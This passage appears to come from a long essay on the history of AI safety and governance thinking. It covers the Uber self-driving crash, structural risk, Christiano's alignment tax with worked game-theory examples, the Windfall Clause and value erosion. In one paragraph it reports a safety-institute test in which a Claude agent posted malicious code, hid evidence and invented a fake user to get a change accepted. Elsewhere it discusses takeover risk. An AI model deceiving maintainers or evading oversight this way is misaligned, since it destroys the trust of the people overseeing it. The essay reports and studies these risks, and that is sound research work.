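Nine months after the article appeared, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its findings partly support the commentators who blamed the car's perception. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classed her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, and never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2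 seconds before impact, when braking within the limits Uber had set could no longer save her.

Uber had also restricted two braking systems. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's software turned it off whenever the software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Uber's software also held back hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency. The company told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory system switched on and with sensors that worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

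Neither technical explanation involves competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the motive matches an investigation by Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal documents. Managers wanted to show the new chief executive a smooth ride, and a product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off emergency manoeuvres for safety reasons. They argued that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the human operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The pressure for a smooth ride is well documented, but its influence on the braking decision is inferred from the timing and from what colleagues believed.

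Other evidence fits the structural account better. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it log more miles without doubling its drivers. Some employees told Business Insider that bonuses rewarded teams for reaching milestones quickly, and Uber later said that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". The NTSB named the unit's inadequate safety culture and weak oversight by Arizona as contributing factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", an image close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own.

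After the crash, Uber moved its radars to other frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on. This may be the strongest support in the record for their argument, because Uber could have made the change earlier but did so only after a death had changed its priorities.

Yet the board found that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, it found, so Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had been paying attention. Although this makes the crash look like a case the structural view sets aside, the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose concerns the level of risk rather than a single death. The board described long spells of distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually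 works. If Uber had put a more careful person in that seat but kept one operator per car and loose supervision, another operator might well have looked away on another night. The way Uber ran its tests therefore made such a crash likely, even though the operator's conduct explains this one.

### Whether incentives put technical safety in second place

The Uber case suggests how technical safety could become subordinate to governance. A developer may leave a safety measure unused, however well it works, if customers, investors or military rivals would punish its use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also give a military example. Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, understood that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and their faster machines put it at a disadvantage. In that situation, better research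 on accidents would ease the pressure to adopt them only if it also removed the disadvantage.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar pressures in the AI industry and warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. It adds that evidence is limited on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

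None of this makes the technical work secondary, because a developer can't adopt a measure that nobody has invented. Suppose researchers have a 20 per cent chance of finding a workable way to align a powerful system, and developers would then have a 50 per cent chance of using it. The chance of ending up with an aligned system is 10 per cent. Raising the first figure to 40 per cent doubles the result, and so does raising the second to 100 per cent. Which improvement is easier to make depends on facts about research and politics, not just on the existence of perverse incentives. The two figures also affect each other. For example, moving Uber's radars to new frequencies was an engineering change that removed one of the reasons for switching off the brakes.

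Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask analysts to "complement" the accident and misuse views with a structural one, without claiming that structure comes first. They want social scientists and historians to join the people already working on AI policy and to collaborate closely with technical experts. They also propose spending more time on norms and institutions, which they acknowledge is difficult. People must agree on what the problem is and where to draw lines, and they need the political ability to punish violations. They also need technical means to check compliance, and developing those is an engineering task.

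They also don't say that institutions are easier to change than machines. They write that domestic regulators tend to lack money and competence, and that internationally no legitimate authority exists to impose a good set of rules. In the avalanche comparison, the steepness of a slope may explain every avalanche on it, but ski resorts close runs and set off small slides on purpose instead of flattening the mountain. Both measures are interventions near the end of the causal chain. As grounds for hope, they cite the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but warn that such agreements may work only for a while. The United States had left the missile treaty in 2002.

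A technical team later drew a different lesson from the size of the structural category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, which Dafoe had since joined, sorts the dangers of highly general AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It splits the old accident category into misalignment and mistakes because ordinary testing should greatly reduce honest mistakes but may not catch a system that knowingly acts against its developers' wishes. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves most structural risks to others, because they are "a much bigger category" in which each risk often needs its own approach. It says that much of its technical work will help with structural risks too, but it doesn't suggest that the people who handle those risks should direct the engineering.

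### A perspective or a category?

Some people who took up the idea treated "structural risk" as a third category alongside accidents and misuse. *What we're missing*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that such risks deserve attention whether or not people design AI safely and use it responsibly. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone objected to this usage in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, drawing largely on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own work. They describe structure as primarily a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is "structural", or how much to prioritise reducing structural risk. It is better to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other interventions.

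On Clarke and Whittlestone's reading, structural risk overlaps with the alignment problem, so one can't estimate the size of each separately and compare them. Some of their examples of structural risk are failures of alignment. In one, competent and well-meaning people gradually hand over control to increasingly advanced AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive. Better alignment methods would reduce this risk, and an agreement to slow down might too, so anyone who attributes all of it to both alignment and governance counts it twice.

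They do keep two groupings, which match the two halves of the 2019 argument. One covers AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The other covers risks that AI makes more likely but that hardly seem to be about AI, such as nuclear war. When a commenter later objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, Clarke replied that the scheme mostly introduced "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". He wrote that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of these. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, an overview published in August 2025, similarly predicts that most real risks will combine misuse, misalignment and systemic effects.

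### The quarrel over "accident"

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on existential risk, made a sharper criticism in January 2023. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, he wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as it is with climate change. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly because others would bear much of the harm, which he considers normal for any technology with large side effects and no regulation. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, and that calling it misuse suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and many people are merely selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal gain. He recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although they had advised against claims about shares of risk like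 his opening one. His claim makes sense if he meant that incentives are an important cause of most of the risk.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that the words can suggest the opposite. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggested to him that the situation was at fault and no particular person or organisation had done wrong. He agreed with Krueger that outside product deployment, "accident" does suggest nobody is to blame. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often the better description, because talk of blame leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

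Shah's objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the structural view to guide policy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name liability as one way to change incentives, but liability laws work by holding particular firms responsible. If "structural" comes to mean that nobody did wrong, that remedy becomes weaker. Krueger's worry is just as practical, since punishing one careless firm achieves little if its rivals feel the same pressure and expect to escape punishment.

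Other alignment researchers defended the distinction. John Wentworth said the word "accident" did not suggest surprise to him, because an industrial accident was typically a "painfully obvious risk" that nobody had dealt with. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to separate an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to. He said newcomers tend to assume that a warning about AI concerns the second case, even after he has told them many times that he means the first. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. He accepted both "accident" and "misuse" as words but objected to dividing all risks between them, though he granted that the distinction had probably been a useful simplification in the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues.

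Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered a case in which someone tries to become a dictator with the help of a powerful AI but fails to align it. He would classify this as an accident, because the would-be dictator's aims make no difference if the AI doesn't carry them out. On this view, the technical problem of alignment comes before the political question of who controls AI, because nobody can control such a system until someone solves alignment.

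Krueger focused on an earlier stage, when people decide whether to build such a system at all. He objected to a chart by Byrnes that seemed to assume developers would need a manual for building advanced AI safely, and pointed out that with enough coordination humanity could forgo dangerous technologies. In another comment, he criticised the AI safety community for ignoring structural causes and for being too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competitiveness. Bensinger's would-be dictator needs a solution to alignment, but if the world could stop him from switching the machine on, it would have time to look for one.

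## 2019–2020: intent alignment as one part of making AI go well, and the alignment tax

Bensinger and Krueger disagreed in 2023 about which comes first, a solution to alignment or a decision not to build dangerous systems. Christiano had already included both in a diagram he showed in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference held in San Francisco. The published version of his talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), starts from the goal of making AI go well and works down to the research he was doing at OpenAI. When he posted the main slide online in October 2019, titled *AI alignment landscape*, he wrote that he often wished people were clearer about some of the distinctions in it.

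### From the whole problem to one technique

Christiano divides making AI go well into three problems: making AI systems competent, getting them to try to do what people want, and coping with their effects. In his example, an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges means well but lacks competence. Even if every AI system were competent and well-meaning, they might still put millions of people out of work, which would fall under the third problem.

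He worked mostly on intent alignment, which he breaks down like this:

- Make AI aligned
  - Pay the alignment tax
  - Reduce the alignment tax
    - Advance algorithms that are easier to align
    - Make existing algorithms easier to align
      - Planning
      - Deduction
      - Learning
        - Outer alignment
          - Learn from a teacher
          - Go beyond the teacher
        - Inner alignment

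Outer alignment means giving a learning system a training objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues that objective. Suppose engineers train a program to reach the end of a maze, and a red arrow marks the end of every training maze. If they then move the arrow, the program may head for it rather than the end. In that case the training objective was right, but the program learned to pursue the arrow instead.

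Outer alignment is easier when a human teacher understands the task, because the system can copy the teacher, learn from the teacher's ratings, or infer what the teacher cares about. Outer alignment gets much harder when people want a system to do things that no teacher could demonstrate or judge. Christiano's preferred answer was to build a better teacher, by a method he calls amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, hands these to several copies of an AI system and assembles the answers. Engineers then train a stronger system to imitate what the group produced, and repeat the process with it. A related proposal, debate, has AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Debate works only if judging an argument is easier than making one, and if lying is harder than exposing a lie.

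In the tree, competence, alignment and coping are all needed, at least to some degree, but paying the tax and reducing it partly substitute for each other, since research that removed the whole tax would leave nothing to pay. A piece of work's place in the tree therefore doesn't show how much it matters.

### Two places for policy

Christiano's diagram puts alignment under the problem of making AI go well and has no box for governance. It therefore differs from the nesting claim, which puts alignment inside governance. Most of what people call AI governance falls under coping with impacts, a separate branch from alignment. The rest falls under paying the alignment tax, which is part of alignment. So in this scheme, a diplomat who negotiates a treaty on safety testing is working on alignment, just as machine-learning researchers are.

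Someone could argue that alignment is part of governance by relabelling the top of the tree, "making AI go well", as "governance". Dafoe's looser formulation of governance is close to that goal. But this would also make competence part of governance, and with it most of ordinary computer science. Few people would accept that, which suggests that the name of a goal is a poor guide to which field contains which.

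In a 2019 comment on Christiano's slide, Shah wrote that some policy work makes it easier to take on extra technical work, some makes it easier to handle impacts, and better coordination often helps with both. His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages that year because of worries about misuse. The concern gave researchers a chance to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, which he put in the first group, and to coordinate on when to withhold models, which he put in the second. The line between the groups is blurry, because one could as easily sort these examples the other way: detecting machine-written text is a way of handling impacts, and withholding a model requires a sacrifice from its developer.

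Shah broadly agreed with the priorities that Christiano drew from the scheme. He reasoned that a system with the right motives would hopefully check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, which would make mistakes of competence less dangerous. He later led an issue of his newsletter on alignment research, *A framework for thinking about how to make AI go well* (Shah, 2020), with the published talk. He had also pointed out that the diagram shows a tax only for alignment, which he attributed to lack of space. He expected coping with impacts to take extra work too, some of it not technical.

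Jack Koch kept most of the tree when he redrew it in 2021, but he questioned which goal belonged at the top, since that goal affects which parts deserve support. If the goal is the best possible outcome for humanity, competence belongs in the tree because incompetent systems can't cure diseases. But if the goal is to avoid existential risk, work on competence arguably does more harm than good because weak systems don't threaten humanity's survival.

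Koch also placed alignment under a wider heading, delegation, which he took from Andrew Critch and Krueger. The simplest case is one person handing a task to one AI system, and alignment research mostly studies that case. Many people handing tasks to many systems is harder. Shah told Koch that solving the simple case would not guarantee a good outcome, but that it was a crisp technical problem researchers could work on in advance, without guessing what governments would do. To Shah, governments, courts, police and antitrust law seemed better placed than technical research to handle the rest. On this account, governance matters a great deal, but alignment researchers have no reason to take direction from it.

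### What the tax is

Christiano credited the idea of an alignment tax to Yudkowsky. Wiktionary traces the phrase itself to Christiano's 2019 talk, where he described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent or intelligent. Yudkowsky had made a related argument in 2017 in the Arbital entry *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. Besides time, the tax can include extra spending on staff and computing, or worse performance once a system is aligned.

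The entry on the *alignment tax* at LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

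Christiano describes two responses to the *alignment tax*, which are to pay it or to reduce it. An Effective Altruism Forum entry on the tax explains that people can get it paid by persuading individual developers or by helping groups of them to coordinate. They can reduce it by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by finding ways to align the kinds already in use.

### A worked example

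Suppose an unaligned system costs $100 million to develop, and an equally capable aligned system costs $130 million. The alignment tax is $30 million, or 30 per cent, which would fall in the medium band of Dafoe's 2018 cost estimates. If researchers then find a cheaper method that lets developers build the aligned system for $110 million, the tax falls to $10 million, which somebody still has to pay. A developer may choose to pay it, rival developers may agree that they will all pay it, or a law may require it.

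Whether a developer would choose to pay depends on more than the size of the bill. Imagine two firms that share a market worth $320 million. Alignment work takes some weeks, so a firm that skips it while its rival does not will release first and take three-quarters of the revenue. Otherwise they split the market equally. Suppose too that an unaligned system costs its maker $40 million on average in lawsuits and lost customers. The figures are invented, but they give each firm the following profit, in millions of dollars:

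| | Rival pays the tax | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays the tax | 50 | −30 |
| Firm skips it | 100 | 20 |

If both firms pay the 10 per cent alignment tax, for example, each takes $160 million in revenue, spends $110 million and keeps $50 million. But whatever its rival does, a firm earns $50 million more by skipping the alignment work. Both therefore skip it, and each keeps $20 million instead of $50 million.

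If one firm had the whole market and the research had not lowered the tax from $30 million, the firm would earn $180 million by skipping the work and $190 million by paying for it, so it would pay. That tax is three times as large as the one the competing firms refused. This result depends on the firm bearing the accident costs itself. If they fell on strangers, the firm would earn $220 million by skipping the work, so it would skip it.

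The two competing firms would also behave differently if they could do the alignment work alongside the rest of development, so that skipping it no longer meant releasing first. Each would then take half the market whether or not it did the work. A firm would earn $30 million by doing the work, even at the original tax of $30 million, and $20 million by skipping it. In this example, avoiding a delay of weeks is therefore worth far more than reducing the financial cost. Dafoe had asked in 2017 whether safety work could proceed alongside development, and the example shows why the answer matters.

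If the delay remains, an agreement or a law has to offset what a firm gains by skipping the work. That gain is $50 million, so the expected penalty has to exceed $50 million, although the tax is only $10 million. If inspectors catch half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed $100 million. An agreement without penalties leaves each firm with the same incentive to break it. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the problems that would remain after alignment, makes this point about countries, arguing that global coordination is usually slow, and hardest to reach where defectors stand to gain a lot and enforcement is weak.

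The example leaves out Christiano's main worry, an AI takeover. A firm can insure against lawsuits, but nobody could sue it after a takeover. In his interview with Filan, he imagined AI systems that want paperclips while humans want to flourish. The future would then be some compromise between the two, and if the systems were much more competent than people, it might be almost entirely paperclips. Such a loss is an externality of the kind Dafoe described, so a developer may accept too small an alignment tax even if it fully understands the danger.

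### How large the tax is now

Measuring the tax is hard because it requires comparing an aligned system with an equally capable unaligned one, and developers rarely build both. Leading companies also don't generally publish how much alignment adds to the cost of their models. The public evidence covers particular methods.

For the methods behind chatbots, the alignment tax has been small and sometimes negative. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions, the extra training used less than 2 per cent as much computing as the original training of GPT-3, the underlying model. InstructGPT lost some accuracy on tests such as translation and reading comprehension, which OpenAI's researchers called an alignment tax, but a change to the training recovered much of the loss. The technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's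 ratings of its answers. Christiano helped to introduce it, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) credits it with enabling the rollout of modern chatbots. It brought a large commercial gain, and companies did not need a treaty to adopt it.

Other methods have a higher alignment tax. In 2025 Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that training reasoning models to avoid harmful answers made them worse at reasoning problems, a loss they called a "safety tax". Their experiments used small models that anyone can download and fairly simple training, so they don't show how large the loss is at the best-funded laboratories.

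These figures also cover only the cost of something less than intent alignment. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, regard human feedback as a temporary fix, because it rewards a system for getting a high score and doesn't teach it to want to help. Christiano's example was a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the code's maintainers stood in its way, the agent hid evidence and created a fake second user to vouch for the change. It deceived people to finish its task even though Anthropic had already paid to train it on human feedback.

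Nobody knows the alignment tax for systems much more capable than people, because nobody has an alignment method for them whose tax could be estimated. Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*: no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If that is right, the tax on superintelligence is currently close to the maximum in the LessWrong entry, where the only safe choice is to go without the system.

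### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano was fairly hopeful when he drew the tree. In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), an interview published a few weeks after the talk, he was one of several people who explained why they were relatively optimistic. He saw no good evidence for confident pessimism. He also thought that people who were not worried then might become worried as human-level AI came closer. This matters because worried people are more willing to accept the alignment tax.

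By 2026 he was much more worried. He gave three talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, according to the AI Safety Foundation's programme, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him opening with the sentence he considered most important, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth as humans are now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. He told the audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident", though Krueger had objected to the word "accident".

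In the interview with Patel, published on 16 November, he put the chance of a takeover in the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them much. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. The estimate he gave Filan in 2021 covered the whole future, so it can't be compared directly with these figures, but he has plainly become more pessimistic.

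Part of the reason is speed. AI systems produced a surge of mathematical results in October 2026, which Christiano told his Toronto audience surpassed the previous decade. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, BetaKit reports. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but it is also where the companies are investing most. These are one researcher's judgements, but they deserve attention because he has worked on the problem for years and used to be among the more hopeful people in the field.

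His proposals concern both branches of the tax. He expects that fixing the ways systems game their grading will help reduce it for the next few generations of models. After that, according to Patel, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving one another. The research that reduces the tax would then have to keep up with the capabilities that make it necessary, and somebody has to pay for the time that research needs.

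He argues that a developer can slow down only if its lead is secure, because a rival state might steal a dangerous model that the company had paused for safety reasons and carry on developing it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his conclusion that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which would take months, possibly 6 to 12. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. On this argument, security is part of the alignment tax. In the worked example, a firm that loses its secrets also loses the lead that allowed it to accept the larger tax.

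If the leading companies paused, they would be paying the alignment tax by agreement. Christiano conceded that few people share his view, but thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. Their leaders had already made commitments towards slowing down in September, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). If a pause covered only algorithms, other developers could still catch up, and the two companies would have to judge whether they were gaining safety or giving up the lead that Christiano wants them to protect. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, where he can press for companies to pay the tax as well as study how to reduce it, though he stressed to Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen.

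## 2018–2020: the problems that aligned AI would leave unsolved

The alignment tax matters because developers may fail to align powerful AI. The strongest argument for the nesting claim instead assumes that intent alignment succeeds, so that every AI system tries to do what its operator wants and is good at it. Between 2018 and 2020, a handful of writers, some of them alignment researchers, described what could still go badly wrong in that case.

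### Operators who want harm

An AI that does what its operator intends will also help an operator who intends harm. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, saw this as a weakness in any account of alignment based on intentions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he wrote that there may therefore be reason to limit the role of intentions, however well an AI follows them.

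Andrew Critch, then at Berkeley, and Krueger applied the point to an extreme case in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They imagine developers who don't care whether humanity survives and who deploy a powerful system for some other purpose, killing everyone as a side effect. Other developers might do the same because a morally confusing argument, perhaps one that an AI system produced, had persuaded them. By Christiano's definition these systems could be aligned, since they do what their developers want. Critch and Krueger call them misaligned because their standard for systems powerful enough to transform the Earth is human survival.

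Lasting tyranny is a less final version of the same problem. Dafoe included it in his 2018 list of catastrophic risks, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, later explained in more detail why AI might make it last. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Most states also need their citizens' taxes, so they have a reason to keep citizens productive. AI systems that watch, police, fight and earn on the state's behalf would remove these constraints.

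Alignment makes this danger worse in one respect. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if people can control them, don't build power bases or defy a leader out of conviction, as officials do. Aligned AI therefore gives a dictator a perfectly loyal army, without the worry that unreliable AI would bring. The argument assumes unequal access to AI. If citizens and rival governments have comparable systems, the dictator's advantage shrinks, though a state that already controls the territory and the computers would still start ahead.

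### Whose values count

One remedy is to build systems that refuse harmful orders, but somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part, how to make an AI system act reliably on a set of values, and a normative part, what values to give it. He considers six possible meanings of "aligned" and finds a problem with each.

| What the system follows | What can still go wrong |
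|---|---|
| A person's literal instructions | King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and everything he touched turned to gold |
| What the person means | The person may be misinformed, irrational or malicious |
| What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People have addictions and spiteful wishes, and those who have had little learn to ask for little |
| What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt others |
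| What is objectively in the person's interest | Theft may be in someone's interest, and interests alone do not settle conflicts between people |
| What the system morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | Somebody has to choose the principles, and people disagree about them |

Gabriel prefers the last option. A principle can leave people free to direct a system within limits, as in John Stuart Mill's rule that people may act as they like unless they harm someone else. People hold many reasonable but conflicting moral beliefs, so he thinks the task is to find principles they could accept as fair, which doesn't require discovering the true moral theory.

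Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part of alignment first and load the values later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. That suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories on which people have rights that nobody may trade away. Choosing a training method may therefore rule out some values. Having a system learn morality from human behaviour does not avoid the choice of values, because engineers must still decide whose behaviour to use and whether to leave out, for example, sociopaths.

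His worry about rights is probably now less pressing as a problem of specification, because developers can train language models on principles written in ordinary language. Whether a model reliably follows them is a separate question. But if the simple thesis is even partly false, the political question needs an answer before the engineers have finished. That makes it hard to divide the work strictly between alignment and governance, or to have one field simply hand its results to the other.

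### Control over a superintelligence, and the proceeds

In a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe described a problem that would remain even if alignment succeeded. He asked how the developer of a superintelligence should arrange control over it and share what it produces. He called this "constitution design" but did not propose a constitution. If a company's nine directors could instruct such a system by majority vote, five people could direct something more powerful than any government. The system's perfect obedience to them would not help anyone decide whether they should have that power.

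Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had gone further on sharing the proceeds. Bostrom had suggested in 2014 that firms pledge to share profits above a very high threshold. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) worked out what such a pledge might look like. A firm would commit in advance to donate part of any profits so large that it could not earn them without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expanded the proposal into a report of the same name.

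The payments work like income tax, except that the bands are based on the firm's profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the world economy.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they assume the world economy will produce $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.41 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits. The small payments in the 1 per cent band are meant to show that the firm intends to honour the pledge and to test whether the arrangement works. In a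 world economy of $100 trillion, a firm with $200 billion in profits would owe $1 billion.

A firm might sign because the pledge's expected cost is small when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that cost at about $650 million in today's terms for a firm with a 1 per cent chance of earning such profits, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Discounting their figures at the 10 per cent a year they state, from 2060 to 2019, gives a cost nearer $1 billion, which is still small beside $488 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues also think American law would allow the pledge, because courts judge a company's decisions by what its managers could expect at the time. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay when the company was small and eventually brought him more than $5 billion.

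O'Keefe and colleagues concede that government taxation of the profits might be better overall than a pledge. But a pledge requires only the consent of individual firms, not a political majority, and it can send money abroad, which most taxes do not. They also worry that firms would evade the pledge through accounting tricks or break it, and they admit that the clause probably can't prevent this on its own.

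The top rate might also discourage investment. The Windfall Clause aims for signatories always to gain by earning more, and a firm that donates 50 per cent of each extra dollar does keep some of it. But a project that returned 20 per cent before tax would return only 5 per cent if a 25 per cent profits tax and the clause both applied to the full return, and few firms would take much risk for that. The bands also apply to each firm separately, so ten companies that each earned 0.1 per cent of world output would together earn 1 per cent of it and owe nothing.

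The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, has since developed the idea of a "Windfall Trust", a fund in which everyone born on Earth would have a share. The institute gives 1 per cent of world output as an example of a threshold, and notes that even the most profitable company is still several hundred billion dollars short of that.

### Values that lose out in competition

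Suppose two delivery firms have equally good AI managers. One firm pays people to review the AI's decisions about staff, which makes its deliveries slightly slower and more expensive. If customers care mainly about price and speed, that firm must drop the reviews or lose business. Each AI system has done what its owner wanted, and perhaps nobody involved wanted the reviews to disappear.

Dafoe had called this value erosion in 2018. His 2020 essay takes the familiar argument that developers in a close race will skimp on safety and extends it to any value that reduces performance. He suggests that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In the long run, he thinks, competition could favour countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that make bad values permanent. He traces versions of the idea to Bostrom's work on human evolution,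 Christiano's worry about "greedy patterns", and the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of an economy in which digital copies of human minds displace biological people. The causes of value erosion are structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because one scrupulous firm can do little to change the outcome.

Critch and Krueger describe an extreme case in which companies run entirely by AI spread from finance and manufacturing into mining, drilling and forestry, until they can supply one another without any human workers or customers. People would then have nothing to trade that the companies needed. If this machine economy grew too strong to stop, its pollution or use of resources could make the Earth uninhabitable for people, even though no single developer had built it or was responsible for its safety. The assumption that every system obeys its operator is hard to apply here, since it isn't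 clear who would operate a company without people.

Competition doesn't always erode values. Most rich countries forbid child labour and tax pollution to some extent, even though these laws cost some people money. But such laws work within a territory, and no comparable authority stands above rival states. So whether value erosion is likely depends heavily on how much international agreement is possible.

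### People's own mistakes

In two posts that LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page dates to December 2018, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked researchers to stop assuming that the human part of a human-AI system was safe. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those in their training, and Dai suspected that human values fail in the same way. An AI that sincerely tried to help could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral judgement couldn't keep up. It might offer pleasures even harder to resist than today's addictive games. In searching for what people most want to hear, it might also come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

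Dai's example is a computer game whose player discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. The player must work out whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first matters if they never intend to resume it, and whether it matters that identical creatures are living in other copies. Human instincts did not develop for situations like this. Dai thought that leaving the game running was not a safe default either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

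His second worry was deliberate manipulation. Once many people have AI systems, each has a reason to use them to change other people's values. Success at persuasion is easy to measure, so AI systems should learn the skill readily. Teaching a system to protect people from manipulation is much harder, because nobody has a clear test that separates manipulation from useful information. In 2020, Dafoe raised the related concern that democracies whose citizens no longer share basic facts would be less able to shape AI competently.

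Shah was not convinced that the comparison with machine learning was so close. He replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when they are on unfamiliar ground, and that this reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Christiano agreed that people behave badly in some situations. He described his disagreement with Dai as mild and mostly about how important and tractable the problem was compared with others. He preferred to stay with intent alignment, where he had the most experience.

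Critch and Krueger also warn that people who hand their work to machines could gradually become physically and mentally weaker, and then mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations. They recommend tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy and memory to detect any decline.

### Many people and many systems

Most alignment research studies one person delegating a task to one AI system, as Koch's redrawn version of Christiano's tree showed. Critch and Krueger mainly argue that this situation is likely to be short-lived once such a system is powerful. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they had not seriously expected to succeed. They can also make money by selling copies, and other laboratories have reason to build their own version. Many people will then be delegating to many systems, even if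 engineers prepared only for one person and one system.

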